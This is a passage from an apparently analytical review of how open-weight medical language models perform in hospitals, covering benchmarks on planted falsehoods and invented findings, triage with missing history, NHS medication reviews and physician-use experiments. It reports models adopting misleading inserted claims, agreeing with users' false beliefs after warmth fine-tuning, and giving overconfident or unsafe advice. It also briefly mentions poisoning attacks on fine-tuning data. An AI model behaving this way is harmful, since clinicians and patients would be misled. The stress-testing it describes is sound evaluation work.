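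The formula puts the threshold at 33% for a ratio of 2:1 and at about 5% for a ratio of 20:1. A model should therefore lean further towards "high" as missed diagnoses become more serious, and further towards "low" as false alarms do. Both shifts occurred in only two of the twelve combinations of model and wording. These were the two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with the original wording. Neither model made both shifts when the researchers rephrased the sentence, and under one paraphrase Qwen 2.5 32B leaned towards "low" as missed diagnoses became more serious.

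Liu and colleagues examined the numbers that each model computes before it produces its answer. From these they could estimate the patient's risk about as well as conventional statistical models do, and they could tell which error the prompt had described as worse. The second finding is partly trivial, since the prompts differ in wording. Both pieces of information were present inside the models as the decision was taking shape, but the models seldom combined them correctly.

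A hospital therefore cannot assume that an instruction such as "a missed case is twenty times worse" will make a model suitably cautious. It also needs to know how cautious the model is without any instruction. All four models tended to answer "high" in that case, but to different degrees. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of those who did not, while Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 98% and 72%. These models date from 2024 and answered with one word, without reasoning first, so newer models may do better. The experiment also covers only one disease and one small dataset.

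### Misleading information

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite several experiments of this kind to argue against unsupervised triage, in which software decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no involvement from a clinician. They say explicitly that they are not concerned with tools for clinicians. Most of the models behind the figures they cite are also proprietary, so a hospital that wants to give its physicians an open-weight model has reason to consult the original papers.

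*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 10,932 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible but false sentence in support of a wrong option, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. Adding these sentences lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

They tested eleven configurations. Eight were proprietary models at different reasoning settings, and three were open-weight models: Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B. On average, the false sentence overturned 51.5% of the originally correct answers. The figure was 59.4% for Gemma and 65.1% for both Qwen and MedGemma. Among the proprietary models, it ranged from 36.1% for GPT-5.4 to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest accuracy on the original questions.

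The open-weight models did worse in a second version of the test, which supplied a true sentence for the correct option and false sentences for all the others. The stronger proprietary configurations lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while the open-weight models lost up to 52.0%. This version is closer to a real record, which often contains a mistaken entry alongside correct ones.

False claims overturned 18.5% of correct answers when they came from patients, and 69.5% when they appeared to come from a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure. Discharge notes are among the documents that hospitals give their models, and an error in one can persist for years as staff copy it into later notes.

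These rates are far higher than the 2.53% that Ping and colleagues found when the false claim came with the question, but the two tests differ in almost every respect, including the models. Zhou and colleagues used exam questions, with false claims that supported one of the listed options, while Ping and colleagues asked open-ended questions about basic facts of diseases. A test designer can evidently produce almost any failure rate through the choice of questions and falsehoods, so neither number is an estimate for a hospital. Suppose a model answers wrongly 60% of the time when a query contains a false guideline claim. If one query in 200 contains such a claim, the model will give three wrong answers per thousand queries. If one in 20 does, it will give 30. A benchmark can measure the 60%, but a hospital can learn how often its queries contain false claims only from its own records.

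Some of the apparent failures in *MedMisBench* may also be defensible. Clinicians reviewed 89 of the questions and found that the original answer clearly remained the best in only 84%. They also judged that 38% of the model answers they reviewed were wrong, relied on the falsehood and could cause serious harm. The reviewed answers all came from proprietary models, and about 84% were wrong, well above those models' overall failure rates. The 38% therefore illustrates how serious the errors can be but does not measure how often the models give harmful answers.

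### Invented findings

The figure that models accept invented findings in 50% to 82% of cases comes from Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. A response failed if it treated the invented detail as real and passed if it expressed doubt or left the detail out.

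GPT-4o, a proprietary model, did best of the six models but still failed in 53% of cases under default settings, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A distilled version of DeepSeek, an open-weight model, did worst, failing in more than 80%. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a later and much larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, in which safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

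A physician is unlikely to enter an imaginary disease, but a typing error or a misheard word can produce the name of a test that does not exist. A simple count of failures does not show how much their consequences can vary. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) raise this objection in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, after testing five models on orthodontic questions, many of which named things that do not exist. They point out that an invented reference and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to act very differently.

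A warning in the prompt makes models less likely to accept invented details and false claims. When Omar and colleagues added a line saying that the input might contain errors, the average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%. In *MedMisBench*, a similar warning reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 points in three models, including the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. A hospital can add such a warning at no cost, but it should also test the warning on accurate records, because it might make a model dismiss findings that are true but unusual.

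Web search helped more, but mainly for the stronger model. On a small set of very difficult questions, it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not test web search with an open-weight model.

### Missing information

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested whether models become more cautious when they know little about a patient, as physicians usually do. They simulated consultations with 1,000 headache patients, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses, and varied how many of 40 clinical features the doctor asked about. They tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b only to play the patients.

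With the full history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 97.5% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini whether the patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture, a test of the fluid around the spinal cord, and let them reply that the information was insufficient. When 80% of the history was missing, GPT-5.2 gave this reply 13.8% of the time, up from 5.2% with the full history. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 3.5% to 7.2%. GPT-5.2's list of possible diagnoses did not get longer.

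The models' advice on urgency became much worse when they were given less of the patient's history. For patients with life- or sight-threatening conditions, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care in 7.0% of cases with the full history and in 42.9% with a fifth of it. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. The numbers of patients were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 42.9% is wide, from 28.6% to 57.1%. The models had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions first. No physicians took the same test, so it is unclear how many of these emergencies they could have recognised from eight facts.

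When the history was at most 40% complete, both models advised against a lumbar puncture for every patient who needed one to check for bleeding around the brain. This is one of the most alarming results, but it must rest on very few cases, since GPT-5.2 gave that advice to only 12.5% of such patients across all levels of completeness.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling a model to ask more questions lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. They also cite a study of 13,917 people in which a systematic symptom interview, completed before the model suggested a diagnosis, worked better than an ordinary chat.

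### What carries over to a physician's assistant

A physician who examines the patient, takes the history and makes the decision removes much of the danger that worries Sivanathan and colleagues. The physician can see that the patient looks ill even if the notes do not mention it. The high rates of unsafe triage therefore do not apply directly to models that assist physicians.

If open-weight models also tend to overlook missing information, a physician who forgot to ask how suddenly a headache began may get a confident answer instead of a reminder to ask. A hospital can reduce this risk by having the software check each question for a fixed list of essential facts before passing it to the model.

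False information is at least as much of a problem when the user is a physician as when the user is a patient. Models more readily accept claims from people who say they are physicians and from text that looks like an official document, and a model used in a hospital receives both. A physician whose question contains a mistaken premise would also find it hard to notice that the answer depends on it.

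### Changes that hospitals make themselves

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Sivanathan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed distress. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its kindest letters to patients could get the same side effect. Medical fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following explicit instructions, as happened with the fully open MeditronFO models. Such a model might therefore be less likely to heed a warning about false information.

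Medical training gave no evident protection against false claims in *MedMisBench*, where MedGemma lost more correct answers than the general-purpose Gemma 4 26B. The two models belong to different generations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes how attackers can use corrupted examples in fine-tuning data to change the behaviour of both open-weight and proprietary models.

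A hospital without the hardware for the full DeepSeek-R1 may install a distilled version, a smaller model trained on the larger one's output. Distilled DeepSeek models had the worst results in both Ping's and Omar's experiments. Ping and colleagues tested neither the full R1 nor the Llama model that the distilled version was made from, so distillation may not be the cause. But a hospital should not treat good results for the full model as evidence about the distilled one.

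Hospitals often lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, to get consistent answers. Omar and colleagues found that this did not significantly improve how models handled invented details. Longer reasoning had mixed effects in *MedMisBench*. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the share of correct answers that a falsehood overturned also rose, from 37.5% to 54.0%. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose and the share overturned fell.

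None of these experiments compared a quantised model with its full-precision original. A hospital that tests its own quantised version needs more than an exam score. If quantisation turns 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 38 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the 40 new errors may include dangerous ones. To find them, the hospital can run both versions on the same questions, with and without planted falsehoods, and ask a clinician to read every answer that changed. If its own computers cannot hold the full-precision version, it can rent a larger server, because the test questions need not contain patient data.

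The effect of language on safety is equally uncertain. Falsehoods overturned 48.8% of correct answers in the Chinese part of *MedMisBench*, compared with 46.4% in the part drawn from MedQA. The two parts contain different questions, so this small difference is weak evidence about the effect of language. The earlier comparison of the Chinese licensing exam with its English translation avoided this problem, but it measured only accuracy. A hospital that works in another language can translate a set of questions and their planted falsehoods, have a clinician check the translation, and compare the model's answers in the two languages.

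## Tests on real patient records

Researchers seldom test medical language models on real patient records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 5% of studies did so. In most of these tests, researchers give a model the records of past patients and compare its output with a reference standard. Nobody acts on the model's advice, so the tests put no one at risk, but they also cannot show what effect the advice would have had.

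*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) reports an early test of open-weight models derived from Meta's Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 patients with common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed these patients less accurately than physicians did. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is now of historical interest.

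### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on reviewing patients' medicines. They picked 300 patients from the general practice records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. A hundred met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule that detects a known danger such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller given to someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred met none of the indicators but had similar ages and numbers of prescriptions. The last hundred came from the remaining population, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277.

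The model received each patient's coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and appointments in date order, without the free-text notes or any reference works. It listed safety issues and proposed what to do about them. One experienced clinician then read the same record alongside the model's output and marked each issue and proposal. The researchers scored the results at three levels.

| Question | Patients counted | Model was right |
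|---|---|---|
| Level 1: did it notice that something needed action? | 206 with a real issue | 206 (100%) |
| Level 2: did it identify all the issues correctly? | The same 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Level 3: did it propose the right action? | The 121 who passed level 2 | 71 (58.7%) |
| Did it leave the patient's medicines alone? | 71 without an issue | 59 (83.1%) |

The 100% sensitivity and the 83.1% specificity come from the first and last rows, and both measure only whether the model flagged any problem. If a patient has two problems and the model finds one of them but adds another that does not exist, the review passes level 1 and fails level 2. A fully correct review identifies the right issues and the right action, or correctly concludes that nothing needs to be done. The model's review was fully correct for 71 + 59 = 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. Among the patients who needed something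 done, the share was 34%.

Most of the failures were partial. In 28 of the 85 reviews that failed at level 2, the model listed only real issues but missed at least one. The other 57 mixed real issues with false ones. Only four of the 121 proposals that reached level 3 were completely wrong. A physician using these reviews could rarely discard a whole review and would have to check every item.

### Five kinds of failure

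The researchers found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | A woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking verapamil, which is dangerous in heart failure. The model advised stopping it immediately, without finding out whether it was controlling her heart rate. |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old woman had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier, which was appropriate near the end of life. The model recommended restarting all four. |
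| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | A woman took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one, but no single tablet provides her dose of 3.75 mg. |
| Factual errors | 25 | In three separate cases, the model took Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for a product containing clopidogrel, a calcium channel blocker and an opioid. |
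| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | The pill was less reliable for a severely obese woman of 27. The model advised her to stop taking it and discuss other contraception afterwards, which would have left her unprotected. |

Of the 178 failures, 25 were factual errors and 153 were errors of context. Normand and colleagues conclude that retrieval and medical fine-tuning, which mainly add knowledge, would not fix most of the failures.

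The researchers' examples suggest that the ratio is too high. In one, the model recommended a lower dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of kidney function alone, although the guideline also requires old age or low body weight. The researchers classed this as a failure to consider the patient. In another, which they classed as a misunderstanding of practice, the model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a 6 mg tablet that does not exist. Checking a drug reference could have prevented both errors. Retrieval would therefore probably help with more than the 14% of failures that the researchers labelled factual, though it would not have shown that the 80-year-old was nearing the end of her life.

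Some of the overconfidence also came from the instructions. The prompt called for specific actions and ruled out vague advice, such as a referral to a specialist with no further detail. One of its examples of a good answer was to stop verapamil immediately. The model also advised stopping verapamil for a patient on a different combination of drugs (first row of the table), which was the only failure that the grading clinician considered potentially severe. The prompt did explain that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a tablet to reach a dose, and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs, but the model still made mistakes on both points.

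A clinician graded how much harm each failure would do if someone followed the advice without checking it. The clinician judged that 48.3% would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm, 7.5% moderate harm and one case severe harm, and that none was likely to be fatal. There were about 14 failures of moderate or greater severity among 277 patients, many of whom the researchers had chosen for their complicated prescriptions. The researchers warn that long-term medicines leave more room for error than emergency treatment does, so the same failures could be more dangerous in other kinds of care.

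The model also did worse for patients taking many medicines, where help would be most welcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reviews scored an average of 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

### False alarms in ordinary use

In this study, 94.5% of the model's flags were justified, but three-quarters of the patients had a real issue. If only 10% of 1,000 patients had one, the model would flag all 100 of them, plus 16.9% of the other 900, or about 152 people. Only 100 of the 252 flags, or 40%, would then be justified. If the rate of fully correct reviews stayed at 34%, about one flag in seven would identify the right issues and the right action.

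Normand and colleagues made their own estimate for the general population, using the 95 usable patients from the last group of 100. They calculated that 41.5% of adults have an issue that needs action, that specificity is 92.3%, and that 90.2% of flags are justified. The share of justified flags is much higher than in the 10% example, mainly because issues are much more common in their estimate.

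The model flagged 46.3% of ordinary patients, so a practice with 10,000 adults would have about 4,600 flagged patients to review. The eight safety indicators that the researchers validated cover only a few serious dangers and apply to about 0.14% of patients at any one time, or 14 in such a practice. The model flags far more patients because it reports any problem it classifies as significant. The NHS already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews, so a practice would need a way to rank the flags before it could use them.

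### Repeated runs and other models

The clinician saw the model's output before judging the record, which may have made agreement more likely. This matters because the output varied between runs. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged in only 62.9% of later runs.

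The specificity of 83.1% is less reliable than it looks, because the model's flags vary between runs. The reviewer found no problems in the 59 patients the model did not flag, but on another run the model would flag about 22 of them. If those flags were false, specificity would fall to just over half. If the reviewer accepted some of them, the reference standard would depend on what the model happened to write on the first run.

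Normand and colleagues put the reviewer's bias at a minimum of 7.9 percentage points, because the reviewer agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases while the model would agree with itself in only 87.8%. That reasoning is doubtful, because an unbiased reviewer can also agree with a model more often than the model agrees with itself. If two runs are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a reviewer who knew the truth would agree with each run 90% of the time. The size of the bias is therefore unknown.

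The content of the reviews varied more than the decision to flag. On the scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst of ten runs on the same patient differed by 0.55 on average, and only 14% of patients received highly consistent reviews.

For these repeated runs, a language model did the scoring, using the clinician's comments as the answer key. The researchers used the same method to compare other open-weight models. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at medium reasoning effort, 0.435 at high and 0.426 at low. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334, MedGemma 27B 0.239 and Gemma 3 27B 0.196. Medical training seems to have helped MedGemma outscore Gemma 3, but MedGemma still scored below gpt-oss-20b, a smaller general-purpose model.

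The comparison is biased towards gpt-oss-120b because the clinician had commented only on that model's output, and the same model compiled the comments into the answer key. If MedGemma had raised a valid issue that both gpt-oss-120b and the clinician missed, the scorer would have marked it as an error. When the researchers added a line to each record that described the patient as White, Asian or Black, the average score stayed between 0.471 and 0.474. This bias does not affect that result, which compares the model only with itself.

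### Inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a study led by Peking Union Medical College Hospital, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, mainly on diagnosis. They used 50 records from ten hospitals and 14 specialties. The models read the physician's admission note with the diagnosis removed, and earned full marks only for a complete and specific diagnosis.

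DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o each earned full marks on 30 of 47 records (64%). The researchers had excluded three admission notes as too ambiguous. With so few records, the true rate could plausibly be between 50% and 76%, and the differences among the seven models were not statistically significant.

The other 36% were mostly incomplete answers. No model was entirely wrong on more than three of the 47 records. Across all models, half of the partly correct answers left out a condition, such as high blood pressure in a patient with acute heart failure. Another third claimed more than the evidence supported, for example by naming the exact type of a benign ovarian tumour before anyone had examined it under a microscope.

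The models also answered 12 questions about each patient's discharge summary. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-4o version both scored 97.7% on questions that asked for a stated fact, such as the reason for admission. On summarising, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5% and the GPT-4o version scored 87.5%. On questions that required clinical inference, such as whether the patient needed urgent treatment, they scored 85% and 87%, respectively.

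Many of the errors in summaries involved numbers. Models left out a blood pressure of 160/100, which is high, or listed a heart rate of 95 as abnormal when it is not. They also tended to be too cautious about urgency and recommended emergency treatment for uncomplicated pneumonia. In a separate test, all seven models produced medical disinformation in most cases when researchers pressed them for it.

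These results are for models from early 2025, which the researchers used through public web interfaces. A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own computers would use different settings. Microsoft's Copilot, which supplied the best GPT-4o version, may have searched the web without being instructed to. The researchers also had the Chinese notes translated into English before giving them to any model.

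Translating the notes could have made the Peking Union test easier. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared models on the same written cases in English and Polish. The open-weight Qwen2.5 chose the right level of urgency in 93.3% of English cases and 76.7% of Polish ones, and Llama 3.3 showed a similar drop. The proprietary GPT-5 fell from 93.1% to 86.7%. The test was small and none of these differences was statistically significant, but they are large enough that a Chinese hospital should repeat the Peking Union test on untranslated notes.

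### Finding and extracting information

Small models can find a stated fact in a long document. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, researchers at Lausanne took 500 French discharge letters and planted two sentences far apart in half of them, one saying that the dinosaur was called Jackson and the other that Jackson was purple. The models had to connect the two sentences to give the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small achieved F1 scores above 0.99. Meditron3-Phi4, a medically fine-tuned model, found the answer in only 61% of the letters that contained it.

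Finding a sentence about a purple dinosaur in a discharge letter is easier than finding an old allergy among hundreds of similar entries, because the dinosaur stands out. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to daily work. Fifteen open-weight models had to extract items such as the type, location and grade of a tumour from about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The researchers compared the models' entries with those of human annotators.

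On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the disease and the language. For five of the seven sets of reports, the researchers also measured how well the human annotators agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, and the best model's score was within 0.05 of it in all five sets.

Spaanderman and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the models perform about as well as expert annotators. They compared each model with the annotators' consensus but compared the annotators with each other. If two annotators each match the consensus on 88% of yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes, they agree with each other on only 79%. A model that matches the consensus on 79% then appears to equal them, although it makes 21 errors per hundred items and each of them makes 12. For each set of reports, the researchers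 also picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt using the same reports on which they measured its score, so a hospital should expect a slightly lower score on new reports.

The comparison between models is more dependable, and it is encouraging for hospitals with modest hardware. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, close to the 0.78 average for those with more than 150 billion. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion, ranked first overall. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters averaged only 0.57. The three medical models averaged 0.73.

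Above that threshold, the wording of the request mattered more than model size. The most effective method split the task into a chain of questions, so that the model established, for example, whether there was a tumour before answering questions about it. This raised scores by an average of 12.7% over a plain instruction.

Some tasks that hospitals call extraction require clinical judgement. The Lausanne researchers asked their six models to find the side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters. The best model, Phi4, scored an F1 of only 0.35, with results ranging from 0.67 for inflammation of the pancreas to 0.09 for rheumatic complications. A letter may mention joint pain without saying whether the drug caused it, so the model has to judge the cause. The researchers also used plain instructions without examples, and the results of Spaanderman and colleagues suggest that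 better prompts would have helped.

The same small models were poor at giving advice. Three clinicians rated the models' diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology patients, and no model reached an average of "satisfied" on any criterion. When the models rewrote 14 discharge letters for patients, the clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability, and a readability formula scored the new versions no higher than the originals. Ten patients are enough to show that a model makes serious mistakes, but too few to show how often it makes them. Newer models of about the same size do far better on medical exams than Llama 3.1 8B, so another hospital should repeat this test with them before it dismisses small models.

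### Fine-tuning for the emergency department

A hospital might train a small model on its own past cases to teach it clinical judgement. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tried this in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, using 2,083 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records. They trained eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 60% of the visits and tested them on another 20%. The models had to assign an urgency level from 1 to 5, name up to three suitable specialties and suggest three diagnoses.

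The main method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It needs less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning and performed about as well. The table compares the best fine-tuned model on each measure with Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used without fine-tuning.

| Measure | Best fine-tuned small model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
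|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Urgency level, with one level too urgent also accepted | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Specialties | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnoses | 68.8% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped. Qwen3-4B, the best model on the first measure, had scored 48.1% before fine-tuning. But of the 33 test patients at level 1, who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters identified eight and Claude identified none. Both assigned most of the patients they missed to level 2. About 91% of the patients in the data were at level 2 or 3, so a model can score well on average while missing the patients for whom triage matters most.

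The labels are also weak. The urgency levels are those that staff assigned at the time, so a model trained on them also learns any mistakes the staff made. The database contains no referrals, so the researchers had Claude derive suitable specialties from each patient's final diagnosis. The small models predicted these labels better than Claude did, probably because they had learned from the training cases how Claude assigned them. Another language model judged the diagnoses.

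Diagnosis, where the small models still lagged, may depend more on broad knowledge than on habits a model can learn from about 1,250 examples. If so, fine-tuning is better suited to tasks with a few fixed answers and local conventions, such as routing referrals within one hospital, than to open-ended diagnosis.

### The cost of recommended care

A language model's advice can be medically defensible but wasteful. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports on a comparison of 200 cases, published in *NEJM AI*, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. In its headline, *La incertidumbre que el algoritmo no puede manejar*, Redacción Médica (2026) attributes the higher costs to the models' difficulty with uncertainty.

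That explanation fits the Peking Union results, where models treated too many patients as urgent. Another possible cause is that physicians often order one test and wait for the result before deciding whether to order another, while a model that has to produce a complete plan lists everything at once. Some of the extra tests might have found a disease that the physician missed, so the higher cost does not prove that they were useless. But unnecessary tests also produce false positives, which lead to further tests and sometimes to harm.

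The factor of 3.2 may not apply to a particular hospital's model, because the cost of the recommended tests varied with both the model and the language in the comparison of English and Polish cases. A hospital can cheaply measure the cost for its own model by running it on the records of past patients and pricing the recommended tests at the hospital's own rates.

### Whether extraction is really easier than judgement

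These studies suggest that open-weight models are good at retrieving information from a record but weaker at interpreting what it means for the patient.

| Task | Records | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted fact | 500 French letters | F1 above 0.99 |
| Answering factual questions | 50 Chinese discharge summaries | 97.7% |
| Filling in data from reports | About 4,000 reports in three languages | 0.70 to 0.95 |
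| Summarising | 50 Chinese discharge summaries | 83.5% |
| Giving a complete diagnosis | 47 Chinese admission notes | 64% |
| Reviewing medicines | 277 English patients | 46.9% fully correct |
| Finding drug side effects | 400 French letters | F1 of 0.35 |

The table alone is weak evidence because its rows use different models and measures. Comparisons within a single study are stronger, and they show the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 14 points lower on summarising than on extraction, using the same discharge summaries. Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfect at finding the dinosaur but scored 0.21 on side effects.

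Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A factual question has one answer, while a complete diagnosis or medication review may have five parts, all of which must be right. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model could therefore score much lower on these tasks even if its judgement on each part is nearly as good as its extraction of facts.

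One result supports this explanation. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* tested DeepSeek-V3 on 154 real emergency patients at a hospital in Zhejiang. The model got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for junior physicians. DeepSeek-V3 got full marks on only 60% of the Peking Union records, where it had to name every important condition. The patients also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap between 90.0% and 60%.

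The Zhejiang study also included a comparison with physicians. The NHS and Peking Union studies did not, so nobody knows how many doctors would have written a fully correct medication review from coded records alone under the same rules. The other available comparisons conflict. A study in *Science* found that a proprietary model outperformed physicians on several tasks, including some based on real emergency room data, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Peter Brodeur, a co-author of the study, told DHInsights (*AI vs. physicians*, 2026) that the team was not suggesting AI was ready to replace physicians.

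In a lung clinic, by contrast, newer proprietary models did poorly. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* found that ChatGPT-5.2's diagnosis agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of 120 patients and Gemini 3 Flash's in 48.3%, compared with 90.8% for the physicians' primary diagnosis.

Models may match junior physicians at naming the main disease in a case that someone has already written up. The evidence of weakness is stronger for tasks that require a complete answer or depend on facts outside the record, such as what the patient wants or why a specialist chose a drug. Most of the NHS failures involved facts of this kind, and strict scoring does not explain the advice to stop a woman's contraception before arranging an alternative.

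### What a record leaves out

The records in these studies are real but not typical. The Peking Union team excluded cases whose diagnosis depended on looking at a scan or on laboratory values that were not available at admission. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients marked as deceased, which is a weakness in a test of triage. Such exclusions usually make the task easier. The NHS researchers, by contrast, deliberately included many complicated patients, so their 46.9% may understate how well the model would do on an average patient.

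A patient record also reflects the clinician's thinking. A physician who suspects a blood clot in the lung asks about leg pain and writes down the answer, so a model that reads the note benefits from that suspicion. In the emergency department study, the patient's history came from the discharge note, whose author may already have known the diagnosis. A model consulted in the first few minutes of a visit would have less information. The NHS model, by contrast, lacked the free-text notes, which might have explained many of the prescriptions it flagged.

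The reference standards are doubtful too. The Peking Union study used the admission diagnosis, which two specialists had checked without seeing what happened to the patient later. If a disease became apparent only on the third day, a model that suspected it from the start would have lost marks. In the NHS study, the reviewing clinician disagreed with the established safety indicators in 22 of 73 cases, so expert rules and an expert reader often differ about what needs action.

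Normand and colleagues had first hoped to take the correct answers from the records themselves. They checked how often patients' medicines changed in the three months after a medication review, and found changes in 30.8% of cases where the review had reported a problem and 30.2% where it had reported none. The review codes were almost useless for identifying which patients had needed a change, so they had to rely on a clinician's judgement.

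## Experiments in which physicians use the models

The tests described so far score a model on its own. A hospital that gives its physicians a model needs to know how well the physicians perform when they use it. Their performance can differ widely from the model's own score because they decide which advice to take.

Suppose a physician alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 90 right. Both are right in 65 cases, only the model in 25, only the physician in 5, and neither in 5. A physician who always follows the model gets 90 right, and one who always knows which answer to believe gets 95. A physician who switches to the model's answer in only five of the 25 cases where it alone is right, and in all five where it alone is wrong, gets 70, the same as without the model.

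In general, the change in accuracy is

*w* × *a* − *r* × (1 − *k*).

Here *w* is the share of cases in which only the model is right, and *a* is the share of those in which the physician switches to the model's answer. *r* is the share of cases in which only the physician is right, and *k* is the share of those in which the physician keeps that answer. Testing a model alone helps estimate *w* and *r*, but only experiments with physicians can measure *a* and *k*.

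The best-known early experiment used OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4 and is now of historical interest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians with access had to decide what to ask and how far to believe the replies, and most of the model's advantage was lost in that process.

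Comparable experiments with open-weight models are scarce. The review *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* found 176 articles on DeepSeek in decision support and treatment planning. Only nine were prospective studies, including two randomised trials.

### A specialised model for rare diseases

One of the largest randomised experiments with an open-weight model tested RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model for diagnosing rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) released its weights, training data and code with *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. The model fits on one of Bonn's eight GPUs.

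The team built RaDaR by training a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 invented cases. To invent a case, a program took a disease's symptoms from a reference database, dropped some and added a few misleading ones, and GPT-4o turned the result into a patient's story. The full DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis, and the team trained RaDaR to imitate it. A final round of training used 14,250 pairs of reasoning about the same case, one ending in the right diagnosis and one in a wrong one, to make RaDaR more likely to produce reasoning that ends in the right diagnosis.

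Chen and colleagues then tested RaDaR on the records of patients with confirmed rare diseases at four hospitals, cutting each record off before the first mention of the diagnosis. They counted an answer as correct if the model's five suggestions included the diagnosis.

| Hospital | Patients | Diagnosis among the five suggestions |
|---|---|---|
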